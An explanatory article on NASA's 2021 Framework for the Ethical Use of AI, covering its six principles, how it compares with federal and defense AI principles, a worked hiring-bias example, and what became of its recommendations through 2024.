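# NASA's 2021 Framework for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence

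## Why NASA wrote the framework and what it drew on, 2019 to April 2021

The *NASA Framework for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, by McLarney, Gawdiak and colleagues (2021), sets six principles for the use of AI at NASA. Under these principles, NASA's AI should be fair; explainable and transparent; accountable; secure and safe; human-centric and societally beneficial; and scientifically and technically robust. The framework also contains questions for project leads, recommendations to the agency and an appendix on machines that might one day match or exceed human ability. NASA published the 35-page document as a technical memorandum, a type of non-binding advisory report.

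The framework has 19 authors, with Edward McLarney of Langley Research Center listed first. Five of them worked at NASA headquarters, four at Marshall Space Flight Center and three at Johnson Space Center. The others came from Langley, Ames, Glenn, Goddard, Stennis and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. NASA's chief information officer saw a need for initial AI guidelines and directed the group to write them with the staff modernizing the agency's digital systems. Ethics experts from NASA's Office of the General Counsel helped draft the framework. The reviewers included NASA's AI and machine learning community, its Data Governance Board and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. NASA's catalogue entry gives the publication date as April 5, 2021, and lists a technical review by a NASA peer committee.

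### What a technical memorandum can require

The framework is a technical memorandum, a format NASA uses for preliminary or specialized findings, such as working papers and quick-release reports. NASA issues its binding internal rules in other forms, mainly NASA Policy Directives (NPDs) and NASA Procedural Requirements (NPRs). Ignoring the framework would therefore not in itself break a rule, but NASA staff must still follow the binding rules it repeats, such as the agency's information security policies and software engineering requirements.

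McLarney and colleagues used "must" for strong recommendations and reserved "shall" for any formal policy that might follow. However, "shall" also appears in a sentence on the scientific method and in every item of a list of six demands on systems that learn, though the wording gives neither passage legal force. The team recommended that NASA turn the text into a NASA Policy Directive (NPD) or NASA Procedural Requirements (NPR), or write one to accompany it, by early 2022.

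### The occasion

A 2019 poll across NASA found more than one hundred applications of AI in the preceding three years and hundreds more projects planned for 2020 to 2022 and beyond. McLarney and colleagues call the poll representative, but they do not report how many people answered or what counted as an application, so the figure is best read as a rough measure of scale. Meanwhile, companies were building AI into ordinary computers and phones, and other organizations had begun to write principles for its use.

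The team used Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, from a 1942 short story, to explain why a few simple rules would not be enough. The law forbids a robot to injure a human being, so a robot that gave vaccinations would break it, since a needle wounds the skin and a small share of patients react badly. The law makes no allowance for time, context and trade-offs, and people disagree about the values that would settle such questions. The team assumed the stated values of the federal government and of NASA (safety, integrity, teamwork, inclusion and excellence). It accepted that nobody would follow the principles perfectly. Practitioners were to weigh them against benefit, cost and risk, without burdening a project with too much overhead.

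The other stimulus came from the White House and its Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which tells federal agencies how to carry out presidential orders. McLarney and colleagues mention guidance that the two published in November and December 2020. The December date fits *Executive Order 13960* (2020), on the government's own use of AI, which President Trump signed on December 3. But the memo never names the order, and its reference for the guidance leads to an earlier OMB draft on regulating AI.

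Executive Order 13960 contains nine principles that civilian agencies "shall" follow. NASA's six cover most of the same ground:

| Principle in the order | Closest of NASA's six | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful and respectful of the nation's values | Human-centric and societally beneficial; Fair | The order cites the Constitution, privacy, civil rights and civil liberties; NASA also asks for a benefit to society |
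| Purposeful and performance-driven | Secure and safe | Under the order, benefits must significantly outweigh risks; NASA sets no threshold |
| Accurate, reliable and effective | Scientifically and technically robust | The order ties each use to what the AI was trained for; NASA adds peer review |
| Safe, secure and resilient | Secure and safe | NASA adds human guidance of machine learning |
| Understandable | Explainable and transparent | Both allow for practical limits |
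| Responsible and traceable | Accountable; Explainable and transparent | Little |
| Regularly monitored | Accountable | The order calls for a means of switching off AI that departs from its intended use; NASA puts shutdown under "Secure and safe" |
| Transparent | Explainable and transparent | The order covers disclosure to Congress and the public; NASA's concern is with users, staff, partners and accident investigators |
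| Accountable | Accountable | The order also obliges agencies to train the staff responsible for AI |

The order's largest omission is fairness. It never uses the words "bias" or "discrimination" and touches on the subject only in its references to civil rights and civil liberties. It also lacks NASA's statement that humans must remain in charge at the current state of AI. NASA's framework lacks the order's threshold for benefits and imposes no duty to inform Congress or the public.

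The order exempts AI research and development, although its principles should inform research aimed at future government use. It also exempts AI in common commercial products such as word processors. NASA's framework covers both. Early research was to follow the principles with some flexibility, and buyers were to consider them even for office software that contains AI.

Unlike the memo, the order was binding on agencies. Each agency had to compile a yearly inventory of its AI use cases, meaning specific applications, and then either change any that conflicted with the order so that they complied or retire them. NASA (2022) later issued a plan for doing so, in which it reported almost 75 use cases. The order gives people outside the government no right that they could enforce in court.

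### How the team drafted the principles

Before writing anything specific to NASA, the team surveyed policies and principles from other agencies and from industry. It found three especially useful. One came from the Defense Innovation Board, which advises the Defense Department, another from the research firm Gartner, and the third from the American Council for Technology and Industry Advisory Council (ACT-IAC), which brings together government and industry technology staff. ACT-IAC's *Ethical Application of AI Framework*, released on October 8, 2020, is an index that scores AI on bias, fairness, transparency, responsibility and interpretability. Unless the team had an advance copy, it made this comparison in the six months before NASA published its own framework.

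McLarney and colleagues put the three lists side by side in a table and concluded that each covers roughly the same ground. In some rows the entries do match. The Board's "Equitable" is beside "Fair" in both of the other lists, and its "Traceable" is beside two versions of transparency. Other rows do not match at all. The Board's "Responsible" is beside Gartner's "Secure and Safe" and ACT-IAC's "Bias", and its "Reliable" is beside "Human-centric, Societally Beneficial" and "Interpretable". The lists line up neatly partly because each has five entries, even where their contents differ. ACT-IAC, for instance, has no parameter for safety or security.

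The team took Gartner's list as its baseline because its elements generalized well, did not overlap, and mapped easily onto NASA's needs. It then checked its work against the other two lists. It also used Gartner's five-level scale of AI adoption, and placed NASA between the first level, early interest, and the second, experimentation. The team expected NASA to move through the remaining levels over the following decade, and argued that NASA would need to pay more attention to ethics as it used more AI.

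NASA's definitions of the five borrowed principles barely depart from the versions that the memo attributes to Gartner:

| Principle | Content of the Gartner version in the memo | Change in NASA's version |
|---|---|---|
| Secure and safe | Privacy, no harm, human guidance of machine learning, risk weighed against benefit | None |
| Fair | Less bias and discrimination, no covert manipulation, support for diversity and inclusion | One preposition |
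| Explainable and transparent | Disclosure of AI's involvement, explainable decisions, intellectual property, risk management, documentation | None |
| Accountable | Responsibility of people and organizations for their systems, with governance structures for oversight | A new sentence on misuse |
| Human-centric and societally beneficial | Obedience to human law, benefit to society, humans in charge for now | One comma |

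Under the new sentence in "Accountable", developers should consider how others might misuse or misread an AI system's results, by accident or on purpose, and limit the harm. This is a practical concern for NASA, whose main product is scientific findings, and the team returned to it when discussing how a misinterpreted result can spread beyond the scientific community.

The two versions are nearly identical, which may make NASA seem to have borrowed more from Gartner than it did. McLarney and colleagues introduce the Gartner guidelines as "expanded", and on the next page they say NASA must extend Gartner's idea of fairness to include diversity and inclusion. The Gartner version they print already mentions both, so some of its wording is probably the team's own.

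The sixth principle does not come from Gartner. The team said it added the principle because of NASA's heritage of using the scientific method ethically. It wanted AI to be grounded in theory and data, tested, documented and open to peer review, like any other work at the agency. None of the five Gartner principles deals with whether a system works accurately, while the Defense Innovation Board had "Reliable" and the executive order had "Accurate, reliable, and effective". The cross-check against the Board's list would have revealed this gap, although the team does not mention it as a reason for adding the principle. The principle's name was apparently still changing late in the drafting, because one passage calls it "Scientifically and Ethically Robust" and all the others call it "Scientifically and Technically Robust".

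### The defense and intelligence counterparts

Executive Order 13960 left out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, which had already adopted their own principles. In February 2020, the Secretary of Defense adopted five principles proposed by the Defense Innovation Board, which say that AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The NASA memo reprints the Board's proposal instead of the adopted text, which was by then 14 months old. The department had changed the Board's statement that humans "should" exercise judgment to say that its personnel "will", and had removed references to combat systems and to "escalatory" behavior.

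The Defense Department's principles apply to all its AI, from weapons to business software, and are meant for the whole chain of command. NASA's team wrote for supervisors, engineers, scientists and business staff, and said much more about how a project might apply each principle. Both lists deal with machines that act far from their operators. The Defense Department's principles call for the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves. NASA's team also considered spacecraft and rovers that must fail gracefully while they wait for delayed instructions from Earth.

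NASA's memo is closer in form to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (July 2020), a guide for intelligence staff who buy, build, use or manage AI. The guide lists ten aims and then many questions, as NASA's appendix for project leads does. Its introduction says it is "not a checklist", and staff are to answer the questions alongside their own agency's procedures. Some of the questions are sharper than NASA's. One asks whether a method without AI could reach the same goal at lower risk, and another asks whether the person accountable for a system knows of that role. Both documents distinguish harmful bias from bias that designers introduce on purpose. Intelligence agencies choose data to focus on foreign targets, and NASA's team would tolerate a known statistical bias if practitioners documented it.

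All of these lists include some kind of transparency and humans who answer for the system. All but the executive order include bias or fairness, and only NASA's includes peer review by the scientific community. Agreement on principles is little evidence that anyone will act on them. In *A Framework for Ethical AI at the United Nations*, a paper from the UN's technology office published three weeks before NASA's, Hogenhout (2021) wrote that many governments and businesses had stated principles and some had issued policies. Hogenhout advised the UN to combine its principles with technical standards, assessment methods, a policy to govern adherence and training for staff. In April 2021, NASA had principles, a set of questions and plans for much of the rest.

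### How the Defense Department's principles have fared

The Department of Defense (2021) soon went further than NASA. Its memorandum of May 26, 2021, reaffirmed its five principles and added six tenets for carrying them out, on governance, the trust of troops, acquisition, requirements, outside cooperation and the workforce. Defense offices had 14 days to name members of a working council, which had 150 days to finish an implementation plan. The plan dates from 2022, after the deadline, and contains 64 lines of effort.

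In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on the results in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It had surveyed officials at 10 parts of the department, each about one AI project. According to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the 10 told GAO that their project's requirements did not align with the tenets. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, and some projects were at an early stage. The 10 projects are a small sample of the 378 use cases the department had reported by February 2026, and GAO cautioned against generalizing from them, as EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) noted.

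The evidence on the department's central effort is independent of that sample. EconoTimes reported that 29 of the 64 lines of effort were unfinished in April 2026, and that the working council had not met between late 2024 and August 2025. The division in charge of responsible AI had filled three of its 10 authorized posts by February 2026 and was unlikely to fill the others. Policy had also shifted by then, with a January 2026 strategy that called for an "AI-first" force. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that month that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". The department agreed with GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and address the staffing needs, but had carried out neither by October 22.

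Alissa Czyz, who directed the GAO review, told NPR that the tenets come from a memo and are "not a department instruction", although the department had signaled that its staff should implement them. NASA's framework had less official backing. A chief information officer had directed its writing, but nobody had ordered the agency to apply it.

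## The six principles and what each asks of a project

McLarney and colleagues defined each principle briefly, then explained in up to about a page what it means for work at NASA. They defined AI as "any computerized capability to perceive, reason, learn, and act". They also covered simple automation that follows fixed scripts, because it could cause similar problems at great speed and scale. The principles apply to rovers and drones, research tools such as anomaly detection in satellite images, and support work such as hiring and procurement, even when a project is classified.

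### Fair

NASA's AI must follow federal laws and policies on equal treatment. The team recognized that these can conflict or change, and it wanted people to decide how to apply them when they do. The glossary has only a dictionary definition of "fair" (impartial, honest and free of favoritism), and the team expected NASA to work out a fuller one with other agencies. A fuller definition matters because statisticians measure fairness in several ways, such as equal accuracy or equal selection rates across groups, and a system can pass one test while failing another.

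Developers must examine how a system's data affects fairness. They must take particular care when the data set is small, or when the rest of the data could outweigh a small but relevant part. The framework names hiring and performance ratings as areas where fairness is especially important.

The principle also covers NASA's own workforce. The agency must offer AI tools to all workers as fairly as is practical, and workers displaced by AI need a fair chance at a new role, possibly with retraining. The team also asked project leads whether they use AI to actively promote diversity and inclusion, which goes further than avoiding bias. *Ethical and Responsible AI as a Means of Diagnosing and Eliminating Bias*, which cites the framework, also presents AI as a way to improve equity.

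### Explainable and transparent

The team distinguished transparency from explainability. A system is transparent if people can inspect its data and decisions during and after use. It is explainable if someone can use that material to explain logically why the system acted as it did, and can confirm that its decisions follow reliably from the expected inputs. For example, a complete record of a rover's camera images and steering commands would make the rover transparent, but an engineer might still have to work out that the rover stopped because it classified a shadow as a rock. The team noted that AI was already difficult to explain and expected this to become harder as systems grew more complex.

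Projects must keep logs that let NASA and other authorities trace the AI's decisions after an aircraft or spacecraft incident, find the fault and improve the system. They must also keep summaries of the AI's decisions in terms that people can understand. The team wanted a retention schedule like those for official records, but did not suggest how long to keep anything. Federal guidance on this came much later and leaves room for judgment. *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records* (Graham, 2026) reports that the National Archives found no single approach that suits every case.

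NASA must also tell people, including employees and partners, when AI algorithms are in use. If a recommender system mines the contents of files or messages, its users must know.

Trust comes under this principle too. The team wanted AI to start with low-level functions and take on more important ones as it proved itself. To make trust easier to measure, it listed five aspects:

- **Consistency:** whether the system behaves similarly in similar situations
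- **Predictability:** whether people can tell what it will probably do
- **Reliability:** whether it fails gracefully, handles exceptions and resists hacking
- **Human alignment:** whether it supports human goals and values
- **Teaming:** whether people and AI can hand over tasks without shifting the blame

Engineers could test consistency by repeating inputs, and predictability by asking operators to forecast the system's behavior. But the memo gives no measure for any of the five, and a system could be consistent and predictable while giving wrong answers.

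### Rules for systems that learn

The memo's most specific demands are six rules for systems that learn. The team introduced them as part of explainability and transparency, although several concern fairness or performance. Each rule leaves an important detail open:

| Rule | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Certify the data sets that operational systems learn from as accurate, suitable in scope and free of unintended bias | Who certifies them, and by what test |
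| Review systems when relevant laws, beliefs or values change, and update data or algorithms as appropriate | Who decides that a belief or value has changed |
| Document learning performance, including accuracy, reliability and limits of scope | Whether to report results separately for each group of people |
| Set minimum performance grades to match how critical the system is and how much safety depends on it | The grades themselves |
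| Have the system notify its operators or owners when it changes its values, scope or beliefs, and explain why | What counts as a value or belief in a machine |
| Audit and test the system regularly while it runs, to check that it still fits human values, objectives and laws | How often |

The rule on changed values and beliefs is probably the hardest to apply. Retraining a typical image classifier can change millions of its numerical weights without changing anything an engineer could identify as a belief.

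### Accountable

Developers must document their code, algorithms and training data in a way that others can trace, and they must follow NASA's software standards. The memo cites NPR 7150.2C, the version then in force. NPR 7150.2D (NASA, 2022) replaced it eleven months later. The requirements vary with the class of software, from systems that carry astronauts down to ordinary office computing.

The team also called for a registry of AI capabilities. Any employee "using, creating, or adapting" an AI capability must register it during development and before deployment, then track problems and improvements for as long as the system exists. Taken literally, this rule would cover everyone who dictates a message on a work phone, since the memo counts speech recognition as AI. The team probably did not intend that, but it did not exempt minor uses.

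After deployment, the main concern is drift, which occurs when a system gradually becomes less suited to its data or operating conditions. For example, a model trained on one sensor may become less accurate as the sensor ages, even if the software hasn't changed. NASA must review deployed systems periodically, perhaps every year or after a major update, and users must be ready for extra maintenance when something unusual happens.

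The framework also says that ultimate responsibility for each system must lie with individuals, or perhaps a hierarchy of them, and that a system made of several parts needs someone responsible for the whole as well as for each part. But it then allows responsibility to rest with a sub-organization or with NASA as a whole, which weakens the demand for a named person.

An appendix on roles is more specific about who does what. Application owners track drift, data scientists build systems according to best practice, lawyers look for legal conflicts, and an internal auditor helps everyone else govern AI use. Procurement, IT and security staff also have duties. The appendix does not explicitly give any of them authority to stop a project on ethical grounds. The team described the list as preliminary and planned to formalize it in a later directive.

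### Secure and safe

A new AI tool must go through an approval process similar to the one for commercial and open-source software, including a security review, scans and supply-chain checks. The framework says security is especially important for AI because the system may run without supervision, attackers may try to hijack it, and a security gap could make runaway behavior more likely. Developers must therefore build in several layers of protection.

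The team also considered situations in which every choice is bad, such as the trolley problem, a thought experiment about whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills fewer people. In such situations, machines must behave "at least as well as humans". The team thought they might do better, because developers have to work through many cases in advance, while a person may face the dilemma unprepared. But it also acknowledged that people find many of these dilemmas difficult or impossible to resolve, so there is no agreed human answer to compare a machine with.

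The more a system puts life or property at risk, the more care its developers must take in design, testing and maintenance. They must provide safety measures, such as operating cautiously in degraded conditions or shutting down gracefully. They must also plan how people and AI will hand control to each other, so that neither is left with a failing task and blamed for the failure.

This principle requires AI to "do no harm", but the team doubted that anyone could apply this to indirect harm. The team left open whether an AI system harms a worker it eventually replaces, and told practitioners to balance such effects.

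### Human-centric and societally beneficial

Much of this principle deals with machines far from their operators. A radio signal takes about 3 to 22 minutes to reach Mars, so a rover cannot wait for approval of every movement. Developers must decide how much autonomy to give such a system and what it should do while it waits for guidance. They must also simulate and monitor its behavior at every level, from single components to groups of connected systems.

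Distance affects what it can mean for humans to "remain in charge", and so does speed, because machines process information far faster than people do. The framework proposes bringing in human guidance at the right decision points and balancing how much people control, how closely and how quickly. On this reading, an operator can be in charge of a rover by setting its limits beforehand, even if the rover chooses its own path.

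On Earth, the principle restricts what NASA may delegate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Performance of Inherently Governmental and Critical Functions*, a 2011 policy letter allows only federal employees to do "inherently governmental" work. The NASA team applied this idea to AI, using the ranking of job applications as an example. It wanted NASA to consider with extra rigor whether people should keep all or part of such tasks, but it did not forbid using AI for them.

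The requirement for human control applies only "at the current state of AI", and the team expected that future advances might lead NASA to reconsider it. It classed all the AI of 2021 as narrow, meaning that it operated below human ability overall, even if it was faster or better at specific tasks. Above this were artificial general intelligence, at human level, and artificial super intelligence, beyond it. The memo does not specify which level or event should prompt NASA to reconsider, or who would make the decision. (Its "super intelligence" is narrower than the current federal term. As NIH's *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains, agencies now use that name for all AI.)

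### Scientifically and technically robust

Developers must check data for bias and errors, including errors in units of measure. They must base algorithms on sound theory, have experts in the field test them for the specific application, and document them thoroughly. They must also verify that each system meets its specification and validate that it does the job people need it for. A program that detects craters might meet its specified accuracy on test images and still be useless to a landing team if it takes an hour to run.

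The team gave data as much attention as algorithms. Projects must track provenance, the record of where data came from and how they reached their present form. Projects that combine sources must make sure the sources match, for instance by using common time codes. If data become corrupted, the project may need to take the system offline until someone repairs the data. Because no data are perfect, practitioners must estimate how confident they can be in their data, then weigh the risk against the cost of better data.

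Projects must also guard against attacks that use data, such as feeding a model false examples during training or misleading inputs afterwards. The framework still allows developers to use adversarial training methods, in which they deliberately set neural networks against each other.

Finally, NASA's AI must go through scientific peer review like any other advance. Practitioners document their work, submit it to the wider scientific community, and defend or improve it in response to comments. The memo applies every principle to classified projects, which outside scientists could not freely review, but it has no alternative procedure for them.

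### The questions for project leads

Appendix B turns the principles into 56 bullet points of questions for project leads and principal investigators: 10 on fairness, 5 on explainability and transparency, 10 on accountability, 13 on security and safety, 6 on human-centric AI and 12 on scientific robustness. Many bullets contain more than one question. The team wrote them to help people begin thinking about ethical AI, and NASA's web page on AI ethics recommends that practitioners use them to guide their work. There is no scoring system, and project leads do not have to submit their answers.

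Some of the questions could change a project's course, such as one about whether the AI capability is "the right thing to do" at all and what unintended secondary effects it might have. Others are easy to satisfy on paper. A project lead could answer 39 of the 56 questions with yes or no, including whether the team is documenting its code well.

The appendix also omits two of the memo's more concrete duties. It has no question about the name of the person responsible for the system or about the minimum performance the project has set. Several other topics appear more than once. Verification and validation come up under both security and scientific robustness, and the handover between people and AI comes up under both accountability and security. The principles therefore overlap in practice, although the team chose Gartner's list partly because its elements did not overlap.

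### A constructed example: screening job applicants

Suppose a NASA office builds a model to predict which applicants meet the requirements for a job. This would not be typical of NASA's AI, because the vast majority of the agency's use cases in 2022 analyzed mission and research data, according to its plan for carrying out Executive Order 13960. But hiring is one of the memo's examples of work where fairness matters most.

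The office tests the model on 1,000 past applications for which it knows the correct answer. Of these, 960 come from a large group of applicants and 40 from a small one:

| Group | Records | Correct | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large group | 960 | 912 | 48 | 95% |
| Small group | 40 | 22 | 18 | 55% |
| Total | 1,000 | 934 | 66 | 93.4% |

The model does little better than chance for the small group, which accounts for 4% of the records but 27% of the errors. This problem can't be seen from the high overall score of 93.4%, because the score would still have been 91.2% if the model had been wrong about all 40 applicants in the group.

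The question most likely to expose the failure, listed under "Fair", is whether the team is actively searching for bias and has allowed for small samples or minority representation. To answer it properly, the office would have to calculate accuracy for each group. The framework also asks whether the team is working with specialists in human resources, law and equal opportunity, who might request the same breakdown. The questions on inherently governmental work would lead the office to consider whether the model should be sorting applicants at all.

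The model's accuracy for the small group is uncertain because it was measured on only 40 records. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 70%. The office would need more data to know how bad the problem is, but even 70% would be far below the result for the large group.

Other questions might not reveal the problem. If asked how it had validated the model, the office could cite the score of 93.4% from its test on 1,000 records. The model would pass if the office had set a minimum of 90% overall, as the rules for learning systems allow, but it would fail if each group had to reach 90%.

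The memo does not specify which kind of minimum to use or set a threshold for acceptable error. Its closest guidance is an example in the rules for learning systems, which says facial recognition must work "equally well across genders and races". If that standard applied to hiring, a gap of 40 percentage points would clearly violate it, but it is unclear whether a gap of three points would. In May 2022, NASA took part in a workshop that experimented with ways to measure AI ethics, which McLarney, Bailey and colleagues (2022) describe in *Event Report for The Ethical Artificial Intelligence Quantification Workshop*.

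### Tensions in the text

The six rules for learning systems all use "shall", the word the team had reserved for formal policy, and so does the passage on who should belong to the proposed ethics advisory group. The team may have been anticipating the policy it hoped NASA would adopt. In NPR 7150.2D, where the word is binding, every "shall" has its own requirement number, and projects submit a table showing how they comply.

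The position on explainability also shifts. The definition says that AI logic and decisions "must be explainable", but the discussion accepts a best effort where capability or resources fall short. This is realistic, since requiring full explanations would have ruled out many neural networks. But the memo doesn't exclude dangerous uses from this allowance. After a crash, investigators must be able to trace the AI's decisions and determine the fault accurately, and a best-effort explanation might not be enough.

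A third problem is what to do when principles conflict. The memo opens with Asimov's three laws of robotics, which are strictly ranked. A robot must obey people unless that would harm someone, and must protect itself unless that would break either of the other laws. NASA's six principles are not ranked. In the hiring example, the office can compare the two groups only if it knows which applicants belong to each, which may require sensitive personal information. Collecting it would help the office check for fairness but reduce applicants' privacy, which comes under "Secure and safe".

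The team left conflicts between the principles to practitioners' judgment because it thought perfect adherence was impossible. There is a good case for this, since a fixed ranking would have to suit both a Mars rover and a hiring tool, and the team's own example of the vaccinating robot showed how badly a simple rule can fail. The memo also offers some guidance by calling for more care where lives are at risk and sending people with doubts to the proposed review board.

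But the people doing the balancing may also be under pressure to finish the project, and the memo does not generally require them to write down what they gave up. NPR 7150.2D is stricter. A project that does not fully meet an applicable software requirement records the risk and its reasons, so a later reviewer can see what the project decided and why.

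## What became of the recommendations, 2021 to 2024

McLarney and colleagues ended the framework by recommending that NASA issue a binding directive, create an AI registry and an Ethical AI Advisory Group, write data guidelines and a detailed handbook, and do further work on human-level and superhuman AI. Only the directive had a target date, early 2022. They left the specific tasks to "one or more of the groups proposed here or the authors themselves", so some might depend on groups that did not yet exist.

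The team also promised an interim directive on roles and a charter for an Ethical AI Review Board, which seems to be another name for the advisory group. By the end of 2024, NASA had made clear progress only on the registry and the expert communities. For most of the other items, NASA's 2022 and 2024 plans and its inspector general's 2023 audit contain no record of completion, although NASA may have done work that these documents do not mention.

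| Recommendation | Status at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|
| Binding NPD or NPR on ethical AI by early 2022 | No record of one; in September 2024 NASA still planned to publish or update its directives on AI |
| Review board charter and interim directive on roles | No record of either |
| Registry of AI capabilities | Inventories since 2022; a new registry in preparation |
| Ethical AI Advisory Group | No record of one; NASA had a different board, made up of senior officials |
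| Communities of AI experts | Active, with more than 300 members in one of them by 2022 |
| Guidelines on data handling, fairness, protection and monitoring | No record of any; a working group was studying what makes data "AI-ready" |
| AI handbook, or AI sections in existing handbooks | No record of either; initial guidance on generative AI went to all staff in May 2023 |
| Follow-on work on AGI and ASI | No record of any |

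The expert communities owe less to the framework than the table might suggest, because NASA's AI and machine learning community already existed.

### An attempt to measure AI ethics

On May 12, 2022, a one-day workshop in Hampton, Virginia, tested a method for scoring how ethical an AI system is. The National Institute of Aerospace hosted the workshop, and AIEthics.World and the chipmaker Intel supplied the method. McLarney helped lead the event for NASA. About twenty NASA experts took part, some online.

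The method, called the Ethical AI Certification and Maturity Model, turns an organization's principles into a score in five steps:

1. Choose the principles and rank them by importance.
2. Write questions that show whether a system follows each principle.
3. Break each question down into factors that someone can measure.
4. Rate the factors from 0% to 100% and assign colored grades from bronze to platinum.
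5. Average the ratings into one score for the system.

The participants practiced on made-up systems, including one for the International Space Station and one for human resources. The organizers had assumed that people would bring measurements, but nobody had any. Intel's facilitator suggested what to measure, and a breakout group estimated the rest. In their report on the event, McLarney and colleagues warned that the resulting principles and measures were only examples, and that a definitive framework for an agency as diverse as NASA would need far more discussion and review.

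The method's use of averages is a weakness even when the measurements are good. Suppose a hiring system scores 95% on five principles and 35% on fairness. Its average is 85%, which hides the failure, as overall accuracy did in the earlier hiring example. Giving fairness more weight would lower the average, but only a separate minimum for each principle would reliably catch the problem.

Terms such as "AI Constitution" and "Ethical AI Genealogy" also confused most participants and frustrated a few. Some asked what was new, since the method resembled tools that NASA already used for risk management and systems engineering. The report recommended using familiar tools and plain terms, and concentrating on the ethical questions. It also noted that priorities vary between fields, so one set of weights would not suit the whole agency. For example, safety of life matters most in aeronautics and space,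 while objectivity matters more in science and bias matters more in human resources.

McLarney planned to continue experimenting with measurement. NASA's September 2022 plan scheduled work to begin that December on a tool for assessing AI against principles, but it did not mention the maturity model. The 2024 plan contains no ethics score.

The framework also led to a training game. *AI Ethics Appendix* (Morales Mojica, Robinson and McLarney, 2023) describes a storytelling game in which players discuss uncertain ethical situations involving AI. The game is meant to make teams consider how a system might affect different people while it is still early in development. The designers drew on the framework, Executive Order 13960, examples of AI use and their colleagues' experience.

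### The response plan of September 2022

In its plan for carrying out Executive Order 13960, NASA named two officials responsible for AI: Bhavya Lal, who headed the Office of Technology, Policy, and Strategy, and Katherine Calvin, the chief scientist. The agency had no central AI office or program and described itself as more a user than a developer of AI.

NASA decided to oversee its almost 75 AI use cases according to their technology readiness level, a nine-step scale that runs from basic principles to a system proven in operation. Levels 1 to 4 counted as early work, 5 to 7 as intermediate, and 8 to 9 as mature or already deployed. Mature systems would be assessed most often, while early projects would mainly receive guidance. NASA expected most assessments to be yearly.

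Readiness is a poor measure of risk among systems already in use, though it is a sensible first filter because a system that nobody relies on yet can do little damage. One NASA center uses image recognition to count free parking spaces. If the agency sorted by readiness alone, this tool would be in the same tier as the software that steers a Mars rover. The plan mentions focusing on "more critical" projects, but it sorts them only by readiness. The framework had instead based the care a project needs on the life or property at risk.

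Under the plan, experts would review AI against the order's nine principles rather than the framework's six. The nine include no separate principle for fairness or scientific peer review, although the plan says NASA's data scientists already check data for bias. The plan never names the framework, saying only that NASA was already "engaged in ethical AI" and had held workshops on the subject in 2021.

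Under the plan, NASA was to select its most mature AI uses for early attention by October 15, 2022, and write a strategy for responsible AI during fiscal year 2023. But the plan set no date for working out how the nine principles applied to NASA's own AI, which reviewers would presumably need to know before they could start. The 2024 plan still listed an AI strategy as future work, due by March 2025.

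### The inspector general's audit

NASA's Office of Inspector General (OIG) audited these arrangements between June 2022 and March 2023 for its report *NASA's Management of Its Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2023). The auditors read federal and NASA policies and spoke to headquarters officials, staff from three NASA centers, and people in charge of AI at other agencies. They did not independently test the inventory data, and they could not reproduce the inventory because no central system held it.

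The auditors counted both the framework and the 2022 plan as progress. Their main criticism was that the framework, the plan and an internal NASA website each defined AI differently. The differences are small but can affect what staff report as AI. For instance, only the plan's definition explicitly covers robots. The framework refers to "computerized" capabilities and the website to computer systems, which could lead staff to report a machine as well as the AI program running on it.

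The staff whom the auditors interviewed had used none of the three and had instead reported AI according to their own understanding of the term. Some classed robotic process automation, software that carries out repetitive tasks by fixed rules, as robotics rather than AI, although the framework had deliberately included such automation.

NASA took two years to compile its first inventory because it had to ask AI users for the information and then check their answers by hand. It submitted a version in March 2022, and the final public version in October was 84% smaller. Officials said they had removed planned and proposed projects.

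Other counts for the same period also differ greatly. GAO counted 390 NASA use cases in fiscal year 2022, including planned ones, MeriTalk reported. GAO put the number of public ones at 375, but FedScoop found only 33 in a consolidated government list. An 84% cut from 390 would leave about 62, not far from the "almost 75" in NASA's plan, so planned projects probably explain much of the gap, though not the figure of 33. Other agencies also had trouble with their records. GAO found incomplete or inaccurate data in the inventories of 15 of the 20 agencies that reported AI uses.

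NASA also could not say how much it spent on AI. It usually managed AI as part of larger projects, and its financial system had no category for AI. Officials told the auditors that they had avoided creating an AI-specific process because they wanted to limit bureaucracy and encourage innovation. They believed existing engineering, science and IT procedures would be enough. NASA OIG disagreed, because it had previously found that NASA's fragmented IT management exposed the agency to unnecessary cyber risk. Without a way to label AI systems, NASA would also struggle to apply any new federal security rules to them.

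The auditors made four recommendations:

- Adopt one definition of AI across NASA.
- Use that definition to maintain the inventory.
- Find a way to classify AI systems, so that NASA can quickly apply federal rules on cybersecurity and monitoring.
- Track budgets and spending for the AI in the inventory.

NASA's managers agreed or partly agreed with the recommendations and described their plans for acting on them. Ten months later, NASA OIG's *Open Recommendations as of March 15, 2024* (2024) still listed the recommendations on the definition, the inventory and spending as open. The one on classification is not listed, but it may still have been open, because the list leaves out 17 sensitive or classified recommendations. The inspector general has since closed the recommendation on a single definition.

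### The compliance plan of September 2024

In March 2024, OMB issued memorandum M-24-10, which set rules for federal agencies' use of AI. NASA's compliance plan, published on September 23 (NASA, 2024), describes a much more extensive governance structure than its predecessor did. An AI Strategy Board is at the top, with the Deputy Administrator as chair and the Chief AI Officer as alternate chair. The board approves NASA's AI strategy and inventory submissions, reviews risk assessments and can issue actions to the rest of the agency. A working group of NASA staff drafts policies, develops the inventory and advises the board.

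The membership of the board differs from that of the advisory group the framework had proposed:

| | Proposed Ethical AI Advisory Group (2021) | AI Strategy Board (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Role | Advise on ethics, support existing reviews and examine possible misconduct | Set strategy and policy, and oversee compliance |
| Mission areas | Several members from each, if the mission wished | The head or deputy head of each mission directorate, or a senior designee |
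| Law, human resources and procurement | Yes | Yes |
| Safety and engineering | Yes | Yes |
| Finance, health and equal opportunity offices | Not listed | Yes |
| Ethicist, philosopher, psychologist and social scientist | Yes | None listed |
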